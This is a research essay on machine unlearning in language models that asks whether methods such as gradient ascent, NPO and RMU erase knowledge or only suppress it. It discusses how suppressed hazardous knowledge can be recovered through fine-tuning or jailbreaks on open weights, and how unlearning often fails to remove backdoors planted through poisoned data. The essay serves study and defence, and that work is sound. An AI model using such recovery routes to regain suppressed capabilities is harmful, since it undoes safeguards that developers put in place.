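# Erasure or Suppression: What Machine Unlearning Does to Knowledge in a Neural Network

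## Machine unlearning and the question it leaves open

Machine unlearning is a group of techniques that change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some part of its training data. A developer may want this because a person has asked for their data to be deleted, because a publisher claims copyright, or because a language model gives too much help with weapons. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this, but it usually costs far too much for a large model. Most methods instead train the finished model a little further to make the unwanted answers unlikely.

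In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write questions and answers about them. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, an existing language model with seven billion weights, Llama-2-7B, on those questions and answers. Afterwards the model answered most of the questions correctly. One question was about what comes next in the career of an invented author called Raven Marais, and the reference answer included an interest in cinematic narratives from various cultures. After two passes of unlearning, the model replied, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..."

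Such a failure has two possible explanations, erasure and suppression. Erasure means that unlearning destroyed whatever the model had stored about Raven Marais. With suppression, the information is still in the model, but the route from it to the output has been weakened, or something newly learned blocks it when the name comes up. Either way, a user who asks the question gets a wrong answer. The stuttering reply also hints at collapse, meaning that the training may have damaged the model so broadly that it would answer unrelated questions badly too.

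### What unlearning aims at

The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. Unlearning turns an original model, trained on both, into an unlearned model. The goal it tries to reach is a retrained model, one trained without the forget set: Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, put the aim as making the original model behave like the retrained one. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write it as a minimisation:

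$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ is the retrained model's output distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible answers. $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that a given method can reach.

Every distribution in this formula describes outputs. A model that had lost the facts in the forget set would reach the minimum, but so would a model whose weights still held them, provided its answers never depended on them. The general definition therefore leaves open whether the facts were erased, and a definition of erasure has to mention the weights.

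The retrained model is also easier to obtain in some settings than in others. For the invented authors, fine-tuning the pretrained Llama-2-7B on only the remaining authors is enough. Raven Marais did not exist before GPT-4 wrote the profile, so this model cannot have learned the facts elsewhere. For knowledge that a model learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, a true reference would require repeating that stage without the relevant documents.

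### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

Training sets a model's weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use, and the model computes its activations afresh for every input. Any knowledge that persists between prompts must therefore be in the weights, but experimenters usually observe activations or outputs. Changing the weights in one place can alter both without changing the weights where a fact is stored.

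Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input and adds its result to it, so later layers work on the sum of everything earlier layers have added.

An attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every token up to that point, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current token's representation. This is how the end of a question can carry information about a name near its beginning.

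An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each token separately. In simplified form, its output is $\sum_i a_i(h)\,v_i$, where $h$ is the current vector, the value vectors $v_i$ are fixed weights, and the coefficients $a_i(h)$ depend on the input. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) recounts how researchers have looked for leftover knowledge in the value vectors in particular. The formula also roughly illustrates the dispute over erasure and suppression. Rewriting a value vector may destroy what it carried, but driving its coefficient to zero for certain inputs leaves the vector intact and unused for those inputs. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token.

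### Four methods

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to lower a loss. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ after $x$. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise this loss on the forget set, in the hope of reversing what training did. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and that it produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

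Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises $-L(S_F) + L(S_R)$, where $L$ is the average loss and $S_F$ and $S_R$ are the forget and retain sets. The second term is meant to repair the damage the first does to everything else.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, comes from a technique for training models on human preferences, in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected answer. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred answers and treated the forget set's answers as rejected ones. The resulting update is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight

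$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ a positive constant. The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 once the answer has become much less likely than it was. In a simple logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift away in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and only with its logarithm under NPO. The brake depends on the probability of the answer alone. It takes hold when the output has changed enough, whatever has or has not happened to the stored information.

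RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations inside the network. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_F}\lVert h(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_R}\lVert h(x_R) - h_{\mathrm{orig}}(x_R) \rVert^2 .$$

The first term pushes the activations $h$ of one chosen layer on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction $u$, scaled by $c$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model.

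Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intended. They class gradient ascent and its variants, including NPO, as attempts at removal, and both RMU and training a model to reply "I don't know" as attempts at suppression. However, they argue that the methods meant for removal may only suppress knowledge in practice.

### Two test sets

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and the retain set covers the rest. Further questions about real authors and general world knowledge test for wider damage.

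Maini and colleagues measure forgetting by comparing the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers. One question, for example, asks for the main genre of an author called Carmen Montenegro, which is historical fiction. For each question, they take a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same format (such as "romance"), correct the probabilities for length, and divide the average for the wrong answers by the probability of the right one. They calculate these ratios over the whole forget set for both the unlearned model and the retrained model, then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of ratios could come from the same distribution. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no clear difference between the two models, which is weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

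WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that models already have. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (March 2024), Li, Pan and colleagues asked specialists to write four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover topics close to dangerous information without revealing it. The paper counts 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on another unlearning method, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Because the material overlaps heavily with ordinary pretraining text, researchers apply unlearning directly to an off-the-shelf model. They then check for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects.

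TOFU provides a clean retrained model for comparison, but it tests knowledge added by a small amount of recent fine-tuning. Results for such knowledge may not hold for facts learned over a whole pretraining run. WMDP tests knowledge from pretraining but has no retrained model for comparison.

### What a wrong answer leaves undecided

Li and colleagues tested several methods on Zephyr-7B, an open model that answered 65.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly before unlearning. Their own method at the time, CUT, is closely related to RMU and steers activations along a direction meant to represent a novice's lack of knowledge. It lowered the score to 29.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

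On four-choice questions, a model that has lost the knowledge will guess and score about 25%. A model that still stores the knowledge, but whose answers no longer depend on it, will score about the same. So will a broken model that always picks the same letter, provided the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. A score near 25% on the forget set is therefore equally consistent with erasure, suppression and collapse.

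Tests on other material can help show whether a model has collapsed generally. With CUT, Zephyr's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 7.20. With LLMU, a method built partly on gradient ascent, the MT-Bench score fell to 1.00 while the biosecurity score fell only to 59.5%, so the model was badly damaged but still answered most of the dangerous questions correctly. General collapse is therefore a poor explanation of CUT's effect. Damage to knowledge closer to the target is harder to exclude, because an average over MMLU's 57 subjects can hide it, and CUT sharply lowered scores on introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to preserve.

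Good results on other material cannot distinguish erasure from suppression, since both would produce them. Examining the outputs more closely helps somewhat. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model's first-choice answer is wrong but the probability of the correct answer has not changed. Measuring accuracy would miss this, but their ratio test can detect it.

Some methods pass that stricter test too. When the task was to forget 20 of the 200 authors, Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with an added retain-set term was the only method to exceed 0.05 while largely preserving the model's usefulness. Its answers to these questions look statistically like those of a model never trained on the 20 authors. But the test still compares only outputs, on a fixed list of questions in their original wording. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own accuracy figures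 have the same limitation, since an unlearned model might keep the hazardous knowledge and refuse to answer. Lee and colleagues go further and argue that output measures do fail to detect knowledge that can be recovered from a model's internal activations. Determining whether the knowledge is gone requires other evidence, such as how the model responds to further training or what its activations contain.

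### Why the difference matters

Ren and colleagues say that suppression can be enough in many commercial settings, as long as the model does not reproduce the material under the conditions its developer expects. That seems right for a chatbot that should stop reciting song lyrics, but less so in the cases below.

Privacy law is the oldest motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well as their training data, and that this reading is still in dispute. If it is correct, a company whose model still encodes a person's details has arguably not complied, even if the model never outputs them. Bogen and colleagues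 also warn that removing data from training does not guarantee anything about outputs. Because models generalise, a model trained on no copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him.

Whether knowledge is erased or only suppressed matters more when a model's weights are public. A company that serves a model over the internet decides who may use it and can watch for attempts to get around its safeguards. Li and colleagues measured accuracy with this arrangement in mind, since outsiders then see only the model's outputs. Once the weights are public, anyone can inspect the activations, edit the network or train it further, and the developer cannot take the release back. An attacker would have to supply erased knowledge again from another source, but could recover suppressed knowledge just by undoing the suppression. This may take little effort, since Ren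 and colleagues review work in which a small amount of fine-tuning on related but harmless text brought back supposedly unlearned information.

The same question applies to negative training in general, meaning any training that lowers the probability of examples marked as bad. NPO is preference training without the good examples, so the method researchers use to make a model forget an author is closely related to the methods developers use to stop a model from being rude or dangerous. Maini and colleagues note that some researchers already describe the removal of bad behaviour as unlearning, though they leave it out of their benchmark. If lowering the probability of the answers about Raven Marais leaves the facts in place, then training against a bad behaviour might also leave the capacity for it in place. This does not necessarily follow, because a fact about one author and a general tendency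 may be stored quite differently. Facts have a practical advantage for research because an experimenter can specify exactly what the model learned and then look for it.

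## What it would mean for knowledge to be erased

Claiming that a model has lost a fact requires a condition that its weights could meet or fail. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) illustrates its condition with the question of whether the World Health Organization started in 1948 or 1949. It started in 1948, but in a hypothetical second world it started in 1949 and every training document gives that date. Developers in both worlds train a model and then apply the same unlearning procedure to the date. If the procedure removes the answer, nobody can tell from the final weights which world a model came from. The weights will still differ from run to run because training involves chance, but the differences will be unrelated to the date.

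Deeb and Roger write the condition as

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0 .$$

$Y$ is the answer, treated as random because it could have been either year. The original model's weights, $\theta$, are also random because they depend on $Y$ and on chance events in training. Applying the unlearning procedure $U$ to them produces the weights $U(\theta)$. $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only when the two are statistically independent.

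### From an attacker's accuracy to bits

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for billions of weights, but an attacker's success puts a floor under it. For a question with two possible answers, of probability $p$ and $1-p$, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

If both years are equally likely, the uncertainty about $Y$ is exactly 1 bit. Suppose an attacker who studies the weights guesses the right year 90% of the time. Once we know the guess, we are unsure only whether it is right, which leaves at most $H(0.9) \approx 0.47$ bits of uncertainty. The guess therefore provides at least $1 - H(0.9) \approx 0.53$ bits of information about $Y$.

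The attacker computed the guess from the weights, and by the data-processing inequality, computation cannot add information about the source of its input. So the unlearned weights also hold at least 0.53 bits. This inference fails if the attacker knew the date beforehand, because the guess would then depend on something besides the weights. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025), a paper on another unlearning method, uses the same inequality to bound what can leak from any later stage of a model.

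An attacker's failure to beat chance proves much less, because the whole bit may still be present in a form that this attacker could not read.

Low accuracy can even be a sign that the information remains. Suppose a procedure makes the model always choose the wrong year. It answers 1949 in the actual world, where the right year is 1948, and 1948 in the imagined world, where the right year is 1949. Anyone who knows about the procedure can reverse the answer and recover the full bit of information. A model that had lost the date would choose the right year about half the time, so accuracy well below chance means the method has left a trace of the right answer.

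No one can train a model in a world where the World Health Organization was founded in a different year, so Deeb and Roger use many separate facts instead of many worlds and count how many an attacker recovers. The facts must be independent, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others. They also restrict the definition to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, but not to choose between 1948 and 1949.

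### Three other definitions

A second definition replaces the imagined world with the retrained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state its exact form as

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model's weights, $\Theta_R$ the weights from training on the retain set $R$ alone, and $\mathcal{L}$ the probability distribution over the weights that a randomised procedure can produce. The equation compares distributions because two honest retraining runs would not give identical weights either.

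*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to practically the same weights. Comparing a model's weights with those of a retrained model therefore cannot prove that they were produced without the forget set. The paper concludes that unlearning has to be a property of the procedure, and that there must be evidence the developer carried it out. Mutual information is also a property of the procedure, because it compares what $U$ would produce in both worlds.

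Exact equality is out of reach for large models, so researchers relax it. A common relaxation, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy, requires for every set $S$ of possible weights that

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. Small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean close distributions. If the retain set is the same in both worlds, this also limits what an attacker can learn about the forget set. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker's accuracy on the founding year cannot exceed about 55%.

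Weaker definitions of erasure compare only the behaviour of the unlearned model with that of a model retrained without the forgotten data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on a test set. Like any comparison of outputs, this does not show what knowledge remains in the weights.

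A third definition requires that the network's internal representations lack the relevant features, meaning properties that later layers can read from the activations. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) trains for this by pushing the representations of forget-set examples towards the statistics of the whole dataset, until they look like those of any other example. However, information can only decrease as it passes forward through a network, so if the new representation is a transformation of an older one, the layers that produced the older one may be unchanged and still hold the information. A fact may also be absent from the activations on some prompts and present on others. Deeb and Roger mention that probes on models unlearned with RMU do not reach high accuracy, although jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) still extract the knowledge.

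The last definition is the most practical: nobody can recover the knowledge within a stated effort. For the founding year, this could read

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr[A(U(\theta)) = Y] \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tau,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is a list or class of permitted attacks and $\tau$ a tolerance. The content of the claim lies in $\mathcal{A}$. It has to fix the computing budget, the access to the weights and the data an attacker may use.

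Passing this test does not imply passing the first one. A developer could encrypt the founding year with a modern public-key cipher, write the result into some unused weights and destroy the private key. The encrypted text and the public key would together determine the year completely, so the full bit would still be there, but no feasible computation could extract it. The example is contrived, but it shows that information can remain in the weights even when nobody can recover it from them.

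The permitted effort must also exclude attacks that supply the answer. Training a model on the sentence "the organisation began in 1948" will teach it the date, whether or not it had learned the date before. Ren and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which an attacker adjusts the numerical vectors that represent the prompt until the model gives a desired answer. Researchers found that this could make a model produce text it had never been trained on, so the adjusted vectors must have supplied the information.

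### A fact that the retained data imply

Suppose a developer deletes every document that gives the World Health Organization's founding date from the training data and retrains the model from scratch. If one remaining article mentions the organization's seventy-fifth anniversary in 2023, a capable model may still work out that the founding year was 1948.

This model meets the retraining definition because it is the retrained model. It fails the other three if it has made the inference, because its weights then depend on the true date, its activations can carry the answer, and a user can get the answer by asking. Yoon and colleagues hold that a correctly unlearned model should be able to answer when the information is also in data it was allowed to keep.

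One might repair the first definition by conditioning on the retained data and requiring $I(U(\theta); Y \mid R) = 0$. Deeb and Roger use a similar condition when they choose facts that can't be guessed from the rest of the training data. A model retrained from scratch always meets the repaired definition, since its weights depend only on $R$ and chance, so the exact retraining definition implies the information definition. But if $R$ fully determines the date, there is no uncertainty left for the weights to reduce, and every model passes, even the original one. It therefore makes sense to test unlearning on facts that the retained data do not determine.

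Bogen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which no retained document implies the fact by itself. A developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model correctly infers something about their health by applying a general pattern in its weights to the details in the prompt. It would be odd to say that the model still stores this person's diagnosis, but the person may feel no better protected.

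### A checkpoint that already had the features

Researchers who work with large models often retrain from a pretrained checkpoint, which may already contain the target knowledge. If Llama's pretraining text included the founding date, fine-tuning it again without that date produces a reference model that still contains it. An unlearned model could match this reference exactly and still hold the full bit of information about the date. Unlearning would then have removed the influence of the fine-tuning data without erasing the fact.

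TOFU's invented authors avoid this problem, but the checkpoint still had general concepts to build on. Llama-2 presumably represented historical fiction before fine-tuning, which then had to add the link between that genre and the name of Carmen Montenegro, an invented author who writes in it. Finding a feature for historical fiction in an unlearned model is therefore no evidence that the link survived, and a definition of erasure based on absent features has to refer to the link.

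An image experiment supports the same point with networks trained without the target. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) compares an image classifier trained on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard photograph collection, with a classifier retrained on only nine. The experimenters froze each network up to a chosen layer, then trained the remaining layers and a new output to tell the removed class from the rest. This was easy with the original network, and it became difficult with the retrained network only when they froze everything up to one of the last two layers. The earlier layers of a network that had never seen the class therefore still carried enough information about the pictures to separate it from the others.

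If erasure required the absence of all relevant features, even a network that never had the data would count as having the knowledge. A more useful requirement is that the unlearned model's representations reveal no more about the target than those of a suitable retrained model.

### A model that no longer works

Replacing every weight with a random number removes the founding date completely. The mutual information is zero, no learned feature survives, and no amount of effort can recover the date from the new weights. Only the retraining definition rules out this solution, because a retrained model can still do everything else. Bogen and colleagues note that unlearning can be effective if it removes so much that the model becomes useless, but they doubt that this counts as success because the removal isn't targeted.

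Broken behaviour is much weaker evidence of erasure than random weights would be. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Their retraining test still restored high accuracy on the forgotten facts. The model's outputs had collapsed, but it had kept much of the target knowledge. Collapse and erasure therefore need separate checks, because either can occur without the other.

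### A fact half lost

Suppose the best possible attacker now names the right year 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. That accuracy alone does not determine how much information is left, so it is not necessarily half a bit.

Unlearning might have made every model equally unreliable, so that each reading of the weights is right with probability 0.75 and an attacker can't tell which readings are wrong. Then $1 - H(0.75)$, about 0.19 bits, remains. Or unlearning might have removed the date completely from half the models and left it fully readable in the others, with the attacker able to tell which is which. The attacker would then always be right about the second group and right half the time about the first. Accuracy would still average 75%, but 0.5 bits would remain. Privacy would be a larger worry in this case, because some people would have no protection and an attacker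 would know who they were.

Partial loss can also make a model's knowledge less precise. If sixteen founding years were equally likely at first, identifying the right one takes 4 bits of information. An unlearned model that can narrow the date to 1948 or 1949, but no further, has kept 3 of those bits, yet it would still be at chance on the question Deeb and Roger use. Whether the fact is gone depends on whether $Y$ means "which of the sixteen" or "which of the two", so anyone who claims erasure has to specify which beforehand.

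Erasure is a matter of degree, even for a single date. A procedure that starts from weights trained on the target probably can't be expected to leave no information about it. An attacker who is right 51% of the time shows only about 0.0003 bits of remaining information, which would matter little. In practice, anyone who claims erasure has to claim that the remaining information is below some level and explain why they chose that level.

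### A skill as against a fact

The founding date has an obvious alternative, but it is hard to say what would vary in place of $Y$ for the ability to write computer code. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their framework does not cover such capabilities, because one cannot divide coding into independent pieces and test one piece after giving an attacker the others. They similarly had to filter the WMDP questions, because some tested skills and others drew on the same piece of information as one another.

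The retraining definition works better, provided there is an identifiable set of training data. Yoon and colleagues consider a company that trained a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and must now remove them. The company must do more than make its model refuse to reproduce those solutions. It must also remove any general improvement in mathematics that a model retrained without them would lack. They call such an effect a derived capability, and suggest testing for it with new problems of the same kind.

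Poisoned training data is a second case. Someone plants a few examples so that a certain trigger later produces bad behaviour, and the concern is that behaviour rather than whether the model memorised the examples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour, even though the forget set was exactly the poisoned data.

Nobody has a list of the documents that produced a capability like those WMDP is meant to measure, so a model retrained without them can't be defined. So far, the only workable definition of erasure for such a capability is that it can't be recovered within a stated amount of effort. Most experiments in this field test facts, and their results may not apply to skills.

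### Should the retrained model be the only standard?

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for closeness to a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set, mainly because every other goal depends on somebody's policy. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France must decide whether it may still output that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. A developer who wants it to forget Stephen King must decide whether that includes film adaptations of his books. These choices can't be settled from the data alone. But once the forget set is specified, what training without it would produce doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

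They also object to treating lower scores as better. A retrained model may still give partly correct answers, by inference or by luck, while the answers of a model that refuses everything barely overlap with the reference answers. The refusing model gets the better forgetting score even though it is further from the target. As with the model that always answers 1949, the correct level is the retrained model's, and a procedure can overshoot it.

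The usual complaint against this standard is that it is expensive to check. Yoon and colleagues reply that the expense does not change the goal, and that researchers can use a stated substitute, such as a checkpoint from before training on the forget set or a smaller retraining study. Yu and colleagues raise a more fundamental difficulty, which is that the order of a language model's training stages affects what unlearning does later.

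The theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models are trained on the same datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Each step of gradient ascent on the forget set multiplies part of that difference by a factor greater than one, so the models' predictions diverge exponentially. Eventually at most one of them can be close to a given retrained model.

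Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, and unlearned the dataset that had taught the models to refuse unsafe requests. In the Llama model with about a billion weights, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 7.9 if the refusals had come first in training, and by 0.18 if they had come last.

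They conclude that equivalence to a retrained model is an ill-posed target for methods that use only gradients on the forget set. That seems too strong a criticism of the definition, because one can compare each model with its own reference, retrained through the same stages in the same order. The theorem still applies after enough steps, since the gap between the two references is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing, but by then gradient ascent will usually have ruined both models. The experiments after a single pass are more informative, because they show that a method can perform well or badly depending on a training history it does not use. The result does not cover methods that also use retained data.

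A retrained model is a necessary control for telling erasure from suppression, because it shows the accuracy, or the level of readable features, to expect from a model trained without the forget set. But matching its behavior is not enough to define erasure. The retrained model may still contain the fact, learned from other data, and an unlearned model that behaves the same way may hold more in its weights. Deeb and Roger's definition of erasure is the one that fits the question here, applied to facts that cannot be inferred from the retained data, with retrained models used to calibrate each measurement.

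Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression differently. They define removal as eliminating the effect of training data on the weights, most clearly by retraining without the data. Suppression covers all attempts to prevent certain outputs, including filters outside the model. They add that a filter for Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so a system may need to keep the information it withholds.

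Labels for the methods therefore vary. Ren and colleagues classify NPO as an attempt at removal, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression of output probabilities because it offers no guarantee about the retrained model. Neither label establishes what NPO leaves in a particular set of weights.

### Can a network lose one item at all?

Some researchers doubt that the distinction between erasure and suppression makes sense for neural networks. They argue that training keeps whatever weights help with prediction, and that the same weights serve many purposes. Something that looks to a person like a single piece of knowledge results from this shared structure, and removing it would mean reorganising the structure. On this view, the network may not contain a separate item that could be present or absent.

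The premise has some support. Ren and colleagues describe knowledge as entangled across millions or billions of weights. They report an experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well for unlearning as changing the regions thought to hold the target knowledge.

Information can be definite without having a location. For example, a thousand randomly tossed coins can store one bit if we arrange for the number of heads to be even or odd. Any 999 of the coins carry no information about that bit, but all thousand together determine it. Tossing any one of them again destroys it. Spreading information out therefore does not by itself make erasure ill-defined or difficult. Erasure is difficult when the information is stored redundantly, or when everything else the same weights do has to be preserved.

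Most of the shared structure, including knowledge of what the World Health Organization is and the fact that organisations have founding dates, would also be the same whether the year was 1948 or 1949, so a procedure can remove the year and keep the rest. The objection therefore holds mainly as a prediction that a small change to the weights, made with little compute, is unlikely to remove something that training built into them in many places. Experiments can test this prediction.

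The objection has more force against broad targets. There may be no good answer to what remains of "knowledge of chemistry" in a model that can still read, calculate and reason about cause and effect. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, place an intermediate level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, at which a model's representations of the target are weaker but not gone. Such a scale suits a broad capability better than a choice between "erased" and "suppressed". For the founding date, bits are a more exact measure.

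### When suppression would do

Another objection is that the difference between erasure and suppression may not matter much, because many developers only need a model to stop saying something. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not strictly require removing information, since a model could in principle resist every jailbreak and still contain the hazardous knowledge.

Researchers disagree, though, about where suppression is enough. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require removal, whereas suppressing outputs may be enough to filter harmful knowledge. Shankar and colleagues nearly reverse this. They call for true forgetting of hazardous knowledge and the intermediate level for memorised personal details, but consider suppression adequate for copyrighted text, where the usual adversary is someone prompting the model to reproduce it word for word.

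They seem to have different opponents in mind. A filter on harmful knowledge may work well against people who can only send prompts. Shankar and colleagues also consider attackers who have the weights and can change them, and they think only true forgetting offers any protection against those attackers. But they define true forgetting as equivalence to a model trained from scratch without the forget set. This doesn't guarantee protection, because the retrained model may still be able to work out a dangerous procedure from the retained documents. Security depends on what such an attacker can recover, whatever its source, and a developer would have to measure that directly.

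Even a developer who is content with suppression is claiming that the model will not reveal the knowledge under some set of attacks, and testing a few of those attacks does not show how the model will fare against the others. Deeb and Roger point out that direct tests have led people to overestimate resistance to jailbreaks, so they favour removal as the more conservative target.

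## Two forms of suppression, and why gradient ascent can produce them

Training can suppress knowledge through disconnection or learned inhibition. Disconnection weakens or cuts the path from the stored information to the output, so recovering the answer requires rebuilding that path. Learned inhibition leaves the path working but adds a computation that blocks or redirects it on certain inputs, so switching off that computation is enough to recover the answer.

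Suppose a model must say whether Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction or romance. The last layer gives each option a score, called a logit. With only two options, the probability of the right one is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the gap between the two logits. Let the gap on a question $x$ be

$$d(x) = k\,s(x) - m\,g(x).$$

Here $s(x)$ is the stored signal that her genre is historical fiction. It equals 1 when the question is about her genre, and $k$ is the strength of the path from that signal to the output. The detector $g(x)$ equals 1 on questions about authors in the forget set and 0 on all others, and $m$ is the strength of the inhibition it triggers. In the original model $k = 2.197$ and $m = 0$, which gives the right answer a probability of 0.9.

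Disconnection lowers $k$ to 0. Learned inhibition leaves $k$ unchanged and raises $m$ to 2.197. The gap is 0 in both cases, so the model can only guess. Erasure would also leave the model guessing, but by changing $s$ until it no longer depended on her genre.

Undoing the disconnection requires finding a working value of $k$, which in a real network means finding many weights that together turn the signal into the right words. Setting $m$ to 0 is enough to undo the inhibition, as is wording the question so that the detector misses it. Learned inhibition may therefore fail on unusual inputs, whereas rephrasing the question does not restore a disconnected path.

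An inhibitor can also reveal the answer it suppresses. If it specifically lowers the score of "historical fiction", the weights behind it must single out that genre, and anyone who finds those weights can read the answer from them, even if the original signal is gone. An inhibitor that only adds a lot of noise to the network contains no such clue.

Part of a path may not be specific to the fact. *TULIP* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, distinguishes forming a fact inside the network from reading it out as the next word. Its experiment replaced activations in a model that had never learned a fact with those from a model that had. From a certain layer onwards, the first model read out the answer as well as the second, though that layer varied widely between inputs. If unlearning cuts the path in these later layers, it damages the general readout process but leaves the fact in place,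 and someone could repair the damage without knowing the fact.

### Refusal, misdirection and false answers

Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, built learned inhibition on purpose. Their method, GRUN, freezes the original weights and adds a small module that changes an activation $h$ into

$$h + g(h)\,\phi(h).$$

The function $\phi$ is a learned change that leads the model away from the forgotten answer. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1, and training pushes it towards 1 on the forget set and towards 0 on the retain set. The module is less than 0.05% of the model's size. Fixing $g$ at 0 restores the original model exactly.

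In their survey, Ren and colleagues argue that a method cannot erase anything if it freezes the original weights. They apply this to LoRA, a popular technique that trains small matrices and adds their product to the frozen weights. The argument is sound as long as someone can separate that product from the original weights. But if a developer publishes only the sum of the two, the stored numbers have changed, and it is not obvious that they still determine the fact.

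Refusal is a behaviour, and learned inhibition is one mechanism that can produce it. The simplest way for a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about Montenegro is to detect such questions and refuse. LUNAR, a method described by Yoon and colleagues, does this inside the network by moving activations on forget-set prompts into a region associated with admitting ignorance. The detector may be too broad. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to reply "I don't know" also tended to do so on common-sense questions.

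However, an inhibited model may fluently name the wrong genre or produce gibberish instead of refusing. In one test, disabling the mechanism that a model used to refuse harmful requests did not bring back the answers it had unlearned, so that mechanism was probably not suppressing them.

RMU, which steers activations on forget-set text towards a random vector, is also closest to learned inhibition. Its loss penalises changes on retain-set text, so the layers it trains have to treat the two kinds of text differently. Dang and colleagues work out the effect on later layers. If the steered activation is $cu + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small error, the logits are approximately

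$$W F(cu) + W J \epsilon,$$

where $F$ stands for the later layers, $J$ for their derivative at $cu$, and $W$ for the matrix that produces the logits. The first term is the same for every forget-set prompt. Only the error can still carry anything about the question, so later layers may contain the fact and never receive the request for it. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes less confident in its tokens and gives wrong or nonsensical answers. Subtracting $cu$ could undo this if $\epsilon$ still contains the original signal. Otherwise someone would have to reverse the changes in the layers that do the steering.

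Training on a false answer, such as "romance", is harder to classify. The new association might replace the old one in the same weights, which would erase it. Or both might remain, with the new one outweighing the old, which would be a form of learned inhibition. Yoon and colleagues call such methods editing and say that they overwrite behaviour without removing the influence of the forget set. The methods indeed don't guarantee removal, but the old association might still disappear in some cases.

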